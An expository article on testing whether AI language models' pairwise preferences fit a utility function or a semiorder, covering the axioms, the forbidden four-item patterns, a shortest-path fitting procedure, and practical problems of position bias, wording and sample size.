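# Testing whether AI models' pairwise preferences fit a utility function or a semiorder

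## Preference relations and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each item in a set, so that whenever a chooser prefers one item to another, the preferred item has the higher number. Economists use utility functions to summarise people's choices. In the last few years, researchers have also tried fitting them to the choices of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They repeatedly ask a model which of two things it prefers, then check whether a utility function fits the answers. If it doesn't, the answers may still fit a semiorder, a looser description in which the chooser prefers one item to another only when its number is higher by more than a fixed amount. Researchers can test both descriptions because each has exact conditions that a set of choices must meet.

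### The questions, and why anyone wants numbers

In this kind of work, a model "prefers" x to y if it picks x in answer to whatever the prompt asks. The questions are short and need not be about what the model likes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two descriptions of the world, labelled Option A and Option B, asked which one the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. The descriptions ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Later studies have both reused and disputed this method. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of one-sentence moral violations and asked for the number of the worse one. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked which of two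 jokes is funnier and which of two US cities has more people.

Utility functions are useful partly because they are more compact than tables of pairwise preferences. Mazeika and colleagues used a list of 500 outcomes, which makes 124,750 possible pairs. Nobody can read a table of that many pairs and say what the model favours, but sorting 500 utilities gives a ranking.

Researchers can use these numbers to compare two models' values, predict choices they have not yet seen, and check a model for leanings that a direct question would miss. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to some of the choices made by seven models and predicted the remaining choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the numbers for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.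 They noted that the same model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

All of this assumes that the numbers describe the choices. A fitting program will return 500 numbers for almost any set of answers, even answers chosen by coin flip, so the conditions have to be checked first.

### Preference relations and weak orders

A preference relation specifies, for each pair of items, whether the chooser prefers the first, the second, or neither. The usual notation has three symbols.

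- x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y.
- x ≻ y, strict preference, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.
- x ∼ y, indifference, means that both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold.

A preference relation is complete if, for any x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* illustrates how this can fail with a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. She may have no ranking of the two, which is called a preferential gap. A gap differs from indifference, which ranks the two as equal. A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" doesn't let a model report a gap or indifference, so a single forced choice makes its preferences look complete whether or not they are.

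A relation is transitive if x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. A complete and transitive relation is a weak order, which is a ranking that allows ties.

Mathematicians often define a weak order through strict preference alone, as *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds* (Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet, 2006) does. This definition requires that x ≻ y rules out y ≻ x, and that if x is not preferred to y and y is not preferred to z, then x is not preferred to z. Indifference is then transitive, so if x ties with y and y ties with z, x ties with z. The items therefore fall into tiers, with ties inside a tier and strict preference between tiers.

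### The theorem for finite sets

A preference relation on a finite set of items has a utility function if and only if it is a weak order. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* prove this by defining u(x) as the number of items that x is at least as good as, including x itself.

If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x ≽ z for every option z such that y ≽ z, so u(x) ≥ u(y).

If x ≽ y fails, then y ≽ x by completeness. So y's count includes everything in x's count, plus y itself, which is not in x's count. Hence u(y) > u(x).

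Together, the two lines imply that x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Conversely, any relation that a utility function represents in this way must be complete and transitive, because "greater than or equal to" is complete and transitive on numbers.

Suppose a model compares four gifts: a bicycle, a parrot, a kettle and an umbrella. It prefers the bicycle to each of the others, is indifferent between the parrot and the kettle, and prefers both to the umbrella.

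| Item | Items it is at least as good as | u |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | bicycle, parrot, kettle, umbrella | 4 |
| Parrot | parrot, kettle, umbrella | 3 |
| Kettle | parrot, kettle, umbrella | 3 |
| Umbrella | umbrella | 1 |

There are six pairs to check, and the numbers get all six right, including the tie. (No item scores 2 because the tied pair count each other.)

The restriction to finite sets doesn't matter here, because any list of outcomes a researcher can put to a model is finite. A complete and transitive relation on an infinite set can lack a utility function. Aleskerov and colleagues give the standard counterexample, which needs an uncountable set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy wrongly claims that even a relation on a finite set can lack a utility function, and cites the same counterexample.

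Mazeika and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues both state transitivity only for strict preference: if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. The theorem needs transitivity of "at least as good as", which the strict version guarantees only when there are no ties. Suppose x ∼ y and y ∼ z, but x ≻ z. These preferences are complete, and they satisfy strict transitivity because only one of them is strict. Yet a utility function would have to give x and y the same number, y and z the same number, and x a higher number than z, which is impossible.

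### What the numbers do not say

The values 4, 3, 3 and 1 in the table represent only the order of the gifts. Replacing them with 100, 2, 2 and 1 leaves all six comparisons unchanged. But the difference between umbrella and parrot goes from twice the difference between parrot and bicycle to about a hundredth of it. The ratios between the values also change. According to the MIT notes, applying any strictly increasing function to a utility function gives another one that represents the same relation, which is why economists call such utility ordinal.

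Differences in utility are meaningful only if the choices meet stronger conditions than those for a weak order. The classic method uses preferences over lotteries. If these obey the axioms of expected utility theory, then, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes, any two utility scales for them can differ only by a positive affine transformation, that is, in their zero point and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Another method infers the distance between x and y from how often a model picks x over y.

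Mazeika and colleagues compare two models by the cosine similarity of their utilities, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The result depends on the spacing of the numbers as well as their order. The exchange rate of ten lives to one means that a model is indifferent between two outcomes, and an ordinal scale can support that claim if both outcomes were on the list. But the researchers got their rates by fitting a logarithmic curve through the utilities of different quantities, and reading a value off the curve between two points also depends on the spacing.

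Utility numbers also do not measure feeling. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure that explained preference. Around 1900, the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure that quantity and that social scientists should keep to comparisons. Modern theory treats preference as the basic notion and utility as a summary of it. When Chawla and colleagues write about a language model's "preferences", they mean that its behaviour can be explained *as if* orderings produced it, and they make no claim about the mechanism. In their city question, for example, a utility function perfectly represents the answers of a model that reliably picks the more populous city, but this is no reason to conclude that the model wants cities to be large.

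A utility representation describes a model's choices but does not show that the model feels or wants anything. Wasson and colleagues make the same distinction for moral choices, where it is more tempting to ignore. They argue that a transitive record is necessary but not sufficient for saying that a model weighs one moral value against another, since a process with no moral content could have produced the same ranking. There is also some direct evidence that models may not want the outcomes they rank high. After fitting models' rankings, Zhou and Ackerman promised the models that good work on a writing task would bring about either an outcome they had ranked high or one they had ranked low. Blind judges picked the high-outcome text 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

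### Cycles

The simplest way a preference relation can fail to fit a utility function is by containing a cycle. Wasson and colleagues describe a model choosing among three military targets, where striking each would cause a different kind of collateral harm. The model judges target A morally worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Numbers for "moral wrongness" would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) larger than itself. The counting method from the proof also fails. Each target is at least as bad as itself and one other, so all three score 2, which would mean they are tied even though the model judged one target worse in every pair.

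That example is hypothetical, but real ones are not hard to find. Chawla and colleagues gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b dilemmas in which a runaway car must kill one of two people. The model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Decision theorists have long argued that a chooser with such a cycle could lose money trade by trade (the "money pump"), but no utility function can represent the cycle even if that argument fails.

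The absence of cycles is stronger evidence against random answering when there are more items. With three items and no ties, there are eight ways to answer the three pairwise questions, and six of them are rankings, so coin flips would avoid a cycle three times in four. Wasson and colleagues compared seven moral principles, which make 21 pairs and about 2.1 million possible sets of answers. Only 5,040 of those sets are rankings, so coin flips would produce one about once in 416 attempts.

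### Why the same question gets different answers

This section has so far assumed one answer for each pair, but a language model may give different answers to the same question because it generates text by random sampling. The model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or single characters, from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

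A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw sticks to the top-scoring token. For two answers with scores a and b, and leaving all other tokens aside, the probability of the first at temperature τ is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/τ)).

If the logit for "A" is one higher than the logit for "B", the model answers "A" about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Temperature changes how often the model gives the more likely answer, but not which answer is more likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the model answers "A" every time. Running a model at temperature zero therefore gives consistent answers but hides the difference between a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split.

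The drawn token can also be something other than "A" or "B", such as a refusal or the start of a sentence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures the probability that the answer is one of the offered options and calls it a completeness index. This differs from completeness in the sense used above, because a model can always choose one of the offered options and still have gaps in its ranking. Answers outside the options are usually rare when the prompt demands a single digit. In the five models that Wasson and colleagues tested, the two permitted labels received at least 98% of the probability on average.

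For one-token answers like these, researchers can sometimes read the probability directly from the model. If the model writes out its reasoning first, its answer depends on that reasoning, which can vary, so researchers have to ask many times and count the answers. Either way, the result for each pair is a choice probability, P(x,y), the chance that the model picks x when offered x and y. Under the definitions in this section, the model either prefers x to y or does not, so researchers have to decide what share of the answers counts as a preference. They also have to restate transitivity for probabilities as stochastic transitivity, which comes in several strengths.

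Lecture slides from Columbia University make a general point about theorems like this one: when certain conditions on the data are necessary and sufficient for a model of choice, testing the conditions is testing the model. For a language model's choices, the first test is whether they fit a single ranking with ties allowed. If they don't, the second test is whether they fit a ranking with a threshold, where the model counts as indifferent between items whose utilities are close together. The earlier triple, with x ∼ y, y ∼ z and x ≻ z, fails the first test but can pass the second if the items have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and only differences above 1.5 count. A cycle such as x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x fails both tests, because each of its three steps would need a positive difference in utility, and the differences around a closed loop add up to zero.

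## Semiorders, or utility with a threshold of indifference

A utility function can represent a set of ties only if the ties are transitive, and people's ties often are not. Luce (1956) observed in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* that the usual theory needs a chooser who can detect any difference in utility, however small. His best-known example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person is offered 401 cups, running from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but prefers the first cup to the last, so no utility function can represent these preferences.

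In *Unit representation of semiorders I*, Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021) trace the point to a 1939 example about bread and cheese, and compare it to the ancient puzzle of the heap of sand, in which taking away a single grain never seems to stop the heap from being a heap.

Luce's solution was to keep the numbers but stop expecting every difference between them to show up in choices. In a semiorder, x ≻ y when u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than a fixed threshold, and otherwise x ∼ y. Suppose the threshold is 1 and four items have these utilities:

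| Item | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Items a and b are 0.6 apart, so they tie. Items b and c are also 0.6 apart and tie. But c is 1.2 above a, so c beats a. Item d beats all the others because the closest one, c, is 1.3 below it.

The mathematics does not depend on why small differences have no effect, so it applies equally to comparisons of the pitch of two sounds or the weight of two objects. For a language model, a tie might be an answer of "no preference", if the prompt allows one, or a nearly even split of answers when a researcher asks the same question many times.

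### The axioms and the theorem

Working out the preferences from the numbers is easy. A researcher has to go the other way, from a table of preferences to a set of numbers, and needs to know when such numbers exist. Luce gave axioms for semiorders, and Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified them to three. For all items x, y, z and w:

1. x ≻ x never holds.
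2. If x ≻ y and z ≻ w, then x ≻ w or z ≻ y.
3. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ w or w ≻ z.

Any relation that comes from a fixed threshold must satisfy all three axioms. Axiom 1 holds because no number exceeds itself by more than the threshold. In axiom 2, whichever of x and z has the higher utility is more than a threshold above both y and w, so it beats both. In axiom 3, x is more than two thresholds above z, so no item w can be within one threshold of both.

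The axioms also make strict preference transitive, although indifference need not be. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ w. Axiom 2, with y in place of z, gives x ≻ w or y ≻ y. Axiom 1 rules out y ≻ y, so x ≻ w.

Scott and Suppes proved that the axioms are also sufficient. If a relation on a finite set satisfies them, each item x can be assigned a number u(x) such that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + 1. The threshold of 1 is only a choice of unit, since multiplying every utility by ten turns it into a threshold of 10. It also doesn't matter whether a difference of exactly 1 counts as a tie or as a preference, since, as Bouyssou and Pirlot note, the numbers for any finite semiorder can be chosen so that no two are exactly 1 apart.

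Infinite sets need extra conditions, which Peter Fishburn studied in 1973. For countable sets, Bouyssou and Pirlot give a new proof that it is enough to rule out endless chains of strict preference that stay between two items.

### Two patterns that no fixed threshold can produce

If strict preference is transitive, a record can break axiom 2 or 3 only if it contains one of two four-item patterns, which mathematicians call 2+2 and 3+1.

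In the 2+2 pattern there are two separate preferred pairs and no preference across them. For example, a model might prefer $200 to $100, and a fortnight's holiday to a week's, but have no preference between either sum and either holiday. Write the two preferences as x ≻ y and z ≻ w. With a threshold of 1, they require

u(x) − u(y) > 1 and u(z) − u(w) > 1,

which add up to u(x) + u(z) − u(y) − u(w) > 2. Two of the ties across the pairs require

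u(x) − u(w) ≤ 1 and u(z) − u(y) ≤ 1,

which add up to u(x) + u(z) − u(y) − u(w) ≤ 2. The same quantity can't be both more than 2 and at most 2, so no utilities work.

The 3+1 pattern is a chain of three items, each preferred to the next, with a fourth item tied to all three. Suppose the model prefers $300 (x) to $200 (y) and $200 to $100 (z), but has no preference between a week's holiday (w) and any of the three sums. Each preference in the chain requires a utility difference of more than 1, so u(x) − u(z) > 2. The ties at the two ends give u(x) − u(w) ≤ 1 and u(w) − u(z) ≤ 1, so u(x) − u(z) ≤ 2. These results contradict each other, so again no utilities fit the preferences.

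Scott and Suppes point out that a researcher can test for a semiorder by checking every set of four items, because no axiom mentions more than four. A failure is also easy to report, since four items and the six answers comparing them are enough to show it.

Scott and Suppes also considered comparisons of differences, such as whether the gap in utility between x and y is larger than the gap between z and w. They proved that checking subsets of a fixed size is not enough for this kind of data. For any size, there is a data set that passes the check on every subset of that size but still has no suitable numbers.

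### Finding the numbers

A researcher who wants the utilities, and not only a yes or no, can turn the whole record into inequalities and solve them together. For the preference x ≻ y, write

u(y) ≤ u(x) − 1.1.

The extra 0.1 replaces "more than 1" with a definite amount, which is easier to compute with. For the tie x ∼ y, write both

u(x) ≤ u(y) + 1 and u(y) ≤ u(x) + 1.

In every line, one utility is now at most another utility plus a fixed amount. Shortest distances on a road map satisfy the same kind of inequality, because the distance to a town is never more than the distance to a neighbouring town plus the length of the road between them. A shortest-path algorithm will therefore solve the system, even though some of the lengths in it are negative. Aleskerov and colleagues call this approach the "potential technique".

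The procedure starts with every utility at 0. In each round, it lowers any utility that breaks an inequality just enough to satisfy that inequality, using the values from the previous round. It stops when nothing changes. The record for items a, b, c and d has four preferences (c ≻ a, d ≻ a, d ≻ b, d ≻ c) and two ties (a ∼ b, b ∼ c).

| Round | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
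| 1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.2 | −1.2 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.2 | −1.2 | −1.1 | 0 |

In round 1, every item that d beats falls to 1.1 below d. In round 2, a falls again because c beats it. Although a and b tie, b is now more than 1 above a, so b drops slightly in round 3. Round 4 changes nothing. Adding 2.2 to every number gives utilities of 0, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.2.

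These values differ from the original 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.5, but they reproduce all six answers. With a fixed at 0, c can be anything above 1 and up to 2, b anything from c − 1 to 1, and d anything more than 1 above c. Items b and c are 0.6 apart in one solution and 0.1 apart in the other, so a researcher can't treat the spacing in a single solution as a measurement. The answers still determine more than a ranking. For instance, they place c between one and two thresholds above a, which an ordinal utility function can't express because it has no unit.

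The ties also help determine the order. Scott and Suppes's proof begins by ranking x at least as high as y if everything that beats x also beats y, and x beats everything that y beats. This puts b above a, even though they tie, because c beats a but not b. The full ranking is d, c, b, a. The proof then assigns numbers from the bottom up, placing each item more than 1 above everything it beats and within 1 of everything it ties with.

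If one answer changes so that b also ties with d, the record contains a 3+1 pattern, in which b ties with every item in the chain d ≻ c ≻ a. Utility must fall by at least 1.1 from d to c and again from c to a, but it can rise by at most 1 from a to b and again from b to d. The loop would therefore return to d with a utility at least 0.2 lower than it started with, which is impossible, so the algorithm would keep lowering the numbers forever. If the numbers are still changing after as many rounds as there are items, such a loop must exist, and the researcher can trace the changes back to find the answers that form it.

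In general, a loop is impossible when it has at least as many preferences as ties, because each preference lowers the utility by more than 1 and each tie raises it by at most 1. This leads to a short proof of the Scott-Suppes theorem. Suppose a record satisfies the axioms but contains an impossible loop. If the loop has any ties and more than two steps, it must contain one of these sequences:

- Two preferences and then a tie, x ≻ y ≻ z ∼ w. By axiom 3, either x ≻ w or w ≻ z. The tie excludes w ≻ z, so x ≻ w.
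- A tie between two preferences, x ≻ y ∼ z ≻ w. By axiom 2, either x ≻ w or z ≻ y. The tie excludes z ≻ y, so x ≻ w.

Either way, a single preference can replace three steps. This removes one preference and one tie, so the loop is still impossible. If repeating this leaves only preferences, transitivity reduces them to x ≻ x, which breaks axiom 1. Otherwise the loop shrinks to a preference and a tie between the same two items, which contradicts the definition of a tie. So a record that satisfies the axioms has no impossible loop, and the algorithm will find its utilities.

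The extra amount of 0.1 has to be small enough not to create false contradictions. With n items, 1/n is always small enough. A loop with more ties than preferences has a slack of at least 1 before the extra amounts are added. It contains fewer than n/2 preferences, so the extra amounts add up to less than a half.

The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used form about 2.6 billion sets of four to check. The same record gives at most 249,500 inequalities, and the algorithm needs at most 500 rounds, so it makes at most about 125 million comparisons.

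### Wider and narrower hypotheses

Every weak order is also a semiorder, because a researcher can space the tiers of a ranking more than a threshold apart. Some hypotheses are looser than a semiorder and let the threshold vary.

In an interval order, each item has its own threshold, so we can picture each item as an interval on the number line instead of a point. The chooser prefers x to y when x's interval lies entirely above y's, and shows no preference when the intervals overlap. A semiorder is the special case in which all the intervals have the same length.

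Intervals of different lengths can reproduce the 3+1 pattern. If the three sums of money have the intervals 0 to 1, 2 to 3, and 4 to 5, and the holiday has the interval 0.5 to 4.5, the sums don't overlap one another but the holiday overlaps all three. An item with a vague description might have a wide interval like this, since "a week's holiday" could mean anything from a rainy campsite to a Greek island.

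The 2+2 pattern is impossible even with intervals. Suppose x ≻ y and z ≻ w, with no preference across the pairs. Since x is not preferred to w, the bottom of x is no higher than the top of w, which is below the bottom of z. Since z is not preferred to y, the bottom of z is no higher than the top of y, which is below the bottom of x. The bottom of x is then both below and above the bottom of z, which is a contradiction.

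A partial order requires only that strict preference is transitive and that no item is strictly preferred to itself, so it allows both patterns. Aleskerov and colleagues weaken the requirements further by letting the threshold depend on the pair of items. On a countable set, that representation exists for any record without a cycle of strict preferences, including records in which x ≻ y and y ≻ z but x ∼ z. The threshold then explains very little, because the researcher can choose a new one for every answer that would otherwise not fit.

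An ordinary semiorder with a threshold of 1 treats a utility difference of 0.99 as a tie and a difference of 1.01 as a preference. *Double threshold orders*, by Tsoukiàs and Vincke, describes models with a second threshold, in which choosers hesitate between indifference and preference when the difference falls between the two thresholds.

A "lexicographic semiorder" compares options on one attribute and, if the difference is below a threshold, compares them on another. This rule can produce cycles, so a lexicographic semiorder need not be a semiorder.

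### How much each hypothesis rules out

A hypothesis that fits almost any record of preferences is hard to refute, so it helps to count the records each hypothesis allows. If a model can prefer either item in a pair or neither, four items give six pairs and 3⁶ = 729 possible records, and five items give ten pairs and 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Four items | Five items |
|---|---|---|---|
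| Weak order | None | 75 (10.3%) | 541 (0.9%) |
| Semiorder | The same for every item | 183 (25.1%) | 2,371 (4.0%) |
| Interval order | One for each item | 207 (28.4%) | 3,451 (5.8%) |
| Partial order | Strict preference is transitive | 219 (30.0%) | 4,231 (7.2%) |
| Any record | No restriction | 729 | 59,049 |

The counts for weak orders come from sorting the items into tiers. Four items can be sorted into one tier in one way, two tiers in 14 ways, three in 36 and four in 24, for a total of 75. The other counts appear in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), in the entries *Semiorders on n elements* and *Number of labeled interval orders on n elements* and in the *Demonstration of the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*.

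The figures for four items can be checked by counting the two forbidden patterns. Four items split into two pairs in three ways, and either item in each pair can be ranked higher, so the 2+2 pattern occurs in 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 records. Removing those from the 219 partial orders leaves 207 interval orders. The 3+1 pattern has four choices for the item outside the chain and six orders for the chain, so it occurs in 24 records. Removing those as well leaves 183 semiorders.

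With three items, 19 of the 27 possible records are partial orders, and all 19 are also interval orders and semiorders. A researcher who looks only at triples can therefore test whether strict preference is transitive, but not whether the threshold is fixed.

Four items are only a slightly better test against random answers. If a model picked one of the three outcomes at random for each pair, it would produce a semiorder about one time in four. With five items, this falls to about one in 25. Ten items have 45 pairs and about 3 × 10²¹ possible records, of which about 14 billion are semiorders, according to OEIS. Random answers would therefore pass about once in 210 billion attempts.

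The semiorder hypothesis is always easier to satisfy than the weak order hypothesis, and the difference grows with the number of items. It allows 2.4 times as many records with four items and 4.4 times as many with five. So if a model's answers fit a semiorder but not a weak order, part of the better fit comes from the looser hypothesis.

These percentages also depend on how often the model ties. If a researcher allows no ties, four items have only 64 possible records, and 24 of them are rankings. All the hypotheses in the table then allow exactly those 24, so adding a threshold allows no additional records. If every pair ties, the record fits all the hypotheses, because every item can have the same utility. Counting more answers as ties, such as every split between 30–70 and 70–30, can therefore change the test's result even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

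### Ties and preferential gaps

A chooser may also show no preference between x and y because of a preferential gap, in which neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds. Tsoukiàs and Vincke call this "incomparability".

A semiorder contains ties but no gaps. With the four items a, b, c and d, a ≽ b and b ≽ c hold because these pairs tie, but a ≽ c does not hold because c beats a. So "at least as good as" is complete but not transitive here. A chooser with gaps can depart from a weak order in the opposite way, with a relation that is transitive but not complete. For example, someone who cannot rank the pyramids against the giant panda may still be consistent about everything else.

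The distinction affects what the utilities mean. If two items tie within a threshold, their utilities are close, and improving one item by more than twice the threshold guarantees that it is preferred. If there is a preferential gap between them, the gap doesn't show how close they are, and even a large improvement may not produce a preference.

A record of strict preferences doesn't distinguish indifference from a missing comparison. Aleskerov and colleagues define indifference as the absence of a preference in either direction, so every unranked pair counts as a tie. Suppose a model prefers $200 to $100 but hasn't ranked either sum against a week's holiday. Utilities of 1.2 for $200, 0.6 for the holiday and 0 for $100 fit the record perfectly, even though the 0.6 represents a comparison the model never made.

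If the model also prefers $300 to $200 and still doesn't rank the holiday against any of the sums, the record contains the 3+1 pattern and no fixed threshold fits. An interval order can still fit if the holiday has a wide interval, so this pattern doesn't prove that there is a gap. If the model also prefers a fortnight's holiday to a week's, but doesn't rank the fortnight against any of the sums, the record contains the 2+2 pattern, which rules out interval orders too. Thresholds that vary from pair to pair would still fit, so identifying a gap takes further questions, such as whether a small improvement to one of two unranked items leads the model to prefer it.

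## Collecting a model's pairwise choices

The tests for a utility function and for a semiorder both require a record that gives a preference or a tie for each pair of items. A language model returns only text or next-token probabilities in reply to a particular prompt, so researchers have to build the record from many replies. The way they build it can create ties and cycles that have nothing to do with the items, or hide real ones.

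### Which items and which pairs

A semiorder and a weak order differ only in how they treat items that are close together, so researchers can't distinguish them with a list of widely spaced items. Chawla and colleagues, who were not looking for a threshold, went down the list of US cities by population and skipped any city within 3,000 people of the last one they had kept. Census estimates are too uncertain to rank cities this close in population, so skipping them makes sense when the question has a right answer, but it also removes some of the pairs most likely to tie. A researcher looking for a threshold needs a finely graded series, like Luce's cups of coffee.

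Graded items also provide a basic check. Zhou and Ackerman asked models about saving different numbers of people or animals, then checked whether saving more members of the same group got a higher fitted utility. If a model fails this check, its answers probably don't depend much on what the options describe.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, took 32 qualities from psychological questionnaires, such as honesty and pride, and asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve. The 32 qualities make 496 pairs, few enough to ask about all of them. Chawla and colleagues also asked about every pair, using 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs.

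With longer lists, researchers usually ask about only a sample of the pairs. Mazeika and colleagues first had the model compare each outcome with a few random others and fitted utilities to the answers. They then repeatedly asked about new pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose items had few comparisons, refitting after each round. This gave more accurate utilities than random sampling for the same number of questions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used the same set-up and made 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, about a tenth of the possible pairs.

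Adaptive sampling estimates a scale efficiently but is less suitable for testing whether one exists. It avoids pairs whose fitted utilities are far apart, where a surprising answer would contradict the fit most. A sample also contains few sets of items in which every pair has been compared. If a researcher asks about a random tenth of the pairs, the chance of including all three pairs in a given triple is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of including all six pairs in a given set of four is about 1 in a million.

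The shortest-path procedure for semiorders does not need a choice for every pair. It can leave out the inequalities for missing pairs and still find any impossible loop among the rest. But fewer inequalities are easier to satisfy, so passing on a sample of pairs is weaker evidence for a semiorder than passing on all of them. Mazeika and colleagues also describe an optional last step that fills in missing pairs with the fitted utility model's confident predictions. A test has to exclude these predictions because they agree with the utilities by construction.

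### Order, labels and wording

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its position in the prompt. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, had five models compare pairs of answer options from exam questions in both orders. The models chose the same option both times in only 67% to 83% of pairs, while random choice would give 50%.

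Those models are old, but newer ones can do worse. When Yazan swapped the options, nearly half of the decisive pairs flipped for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. But *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found that the decision model Jev flipped on fewer than 9% of pairs in two political science studies. In one of them, Jev leaned toward the second option, the opposite of its documented tendency, so a researcher can't assume that a bias measured in one study will be the same in another.

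The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means asking about each pair equally often in both orders. Let P₁ be the probability that the model picks x when x comes first, and P₂ the probability that it picks x when x comes second. The counterbalanced choice probability is

P(x,y) = (P₁ + P₂)/2.

If the model picks x 90% of the time when x comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, the average is 70%. Half the difference, 20 percentage points, measures the effect of position. With only one order, the researcher would see either 90% or 50% and couldn't separate the preference from the effect of position.

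Averaging the choice rates from the two presentation orders doesn't fully remove the position bias. Suppose a model would pick x 73% of the time without the bias, which is a log-odds of 1 (the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27), and that coming first adds 2 to an option's log-odds. The model then picks x 95% of the time when x comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, which is still above half but below the unbiased 73%. Averaging the log-odds, 3 and −1, recovers the original 1. This works when the researcher has exact probabilities, but if the model picks x in ten samples out of ten, the estimated log-odds are infinite.

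A model may also favour the letter "A", wherever it appears. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that this label bias is stronger than position bias. If the first option is always A, swapping the items averages out both biases but can't show which one affected the choices. Chawla and colleagues labelled the two options with random letters from the alphabet.

The choice of labels may not affect the overall ranking much. Zhao and colleagues got similar rankings with letters, numbers and Roman numerals, and Mazeika and colleagues got highly correlated utilities from GPT-4o with labels such as Red/Blue and 1/2. But many pairs can be unstable even when the correlation is high. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982, even though the winner changed in almost one pair in eleven. Tests of transitivity or of a threshold depend on individual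 pairs, so they can fail even when the overall ranking looks stable.

Asking the question in several wordings helps keep the results from depending on one phrasing. For the jokes, Chawla and colleagues used four prompts, made from two ways of asking for the funnier joke, each with and without a line casting the model as a professional comedian. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) used five templates to ask which of two values should take priority.

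All the wordings must be versions of the same question. Yazan varied whether the update would go to the model itself or to another AI assistant, and the share of comparisons that "satisfaction with what it is" won with Gemma4-31B rose from 8.1% to 41.9%. An average of those two figures would not be a result for either question. Mixing wordings can also produce a cycle when the choices under each wording form a consistent ranking, just as a majority vote can be cyclic when every voter is consistent. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated their transitivity test within each combination of wording and order.

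### How many answers per pair

Suppose a model picks x over y 60% of the time. To distinguish this from an even split, a researcher needs about 200 answers. More exactly, for a true choice probability p, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) needs about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

answers.

| True choice probability | Answers needed |
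|---|---|
| 0.55 | 783 |
| 0.60 | 194 |
| 0.70 | 47 |
| 0.80 | 20 |

Few designs collect close to 200 answers per pair. Mazeika and colleagues usually asked about each pair ten times in each order, for 20 answers per pair. That is enough to detect an 80–20 split, but it would detect a 60–40 split only about 13% of the time. Yazan collected one answer per order in each framing. Such small samples are a serious problem for a test that must classify each pair as a preference or a tie, but less of a problem for fitting a scale, because the fit combines information from many pairs. At 200 answers per pair, 50 items require 245,000 answers.

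Many of those answers would be redundant, because models often give the same answer every time. When *JEV versus LLMs* repeated 493 identical requests, the winner stayed the same in 98.6% of cases. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7% of item-model combinations produced the same answer in all 33 draws, including 12 with the option order reversed. Thirty-three identical answers show, with 95% confidence, that the model gives that answer more than 91% of the time. A researcher can avoid most of the requests by asking a few times about every pair and then, under a rule fixed in advance, asking more times about the pairs whose first answers differed.

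The repeats should also cover different prompts, because 200 answers to one prompt mostly reflect that prompt rather than the model's preference between the two options. For example, 200 answers can be divided into 25 for each combination of two orders and four wordings. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested GPT-4 on job candidates designed to be equally attractive, so even splits were expected. GPT-4's choice probabilities were often near zero or one, and they changed when the candidates appeared in a different order.

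### Reading the choice

Researchers can ask a model the same question many times and count how often it picks each option, read the probabilities of the first token in its answer, or let it reason and then record its final answer.

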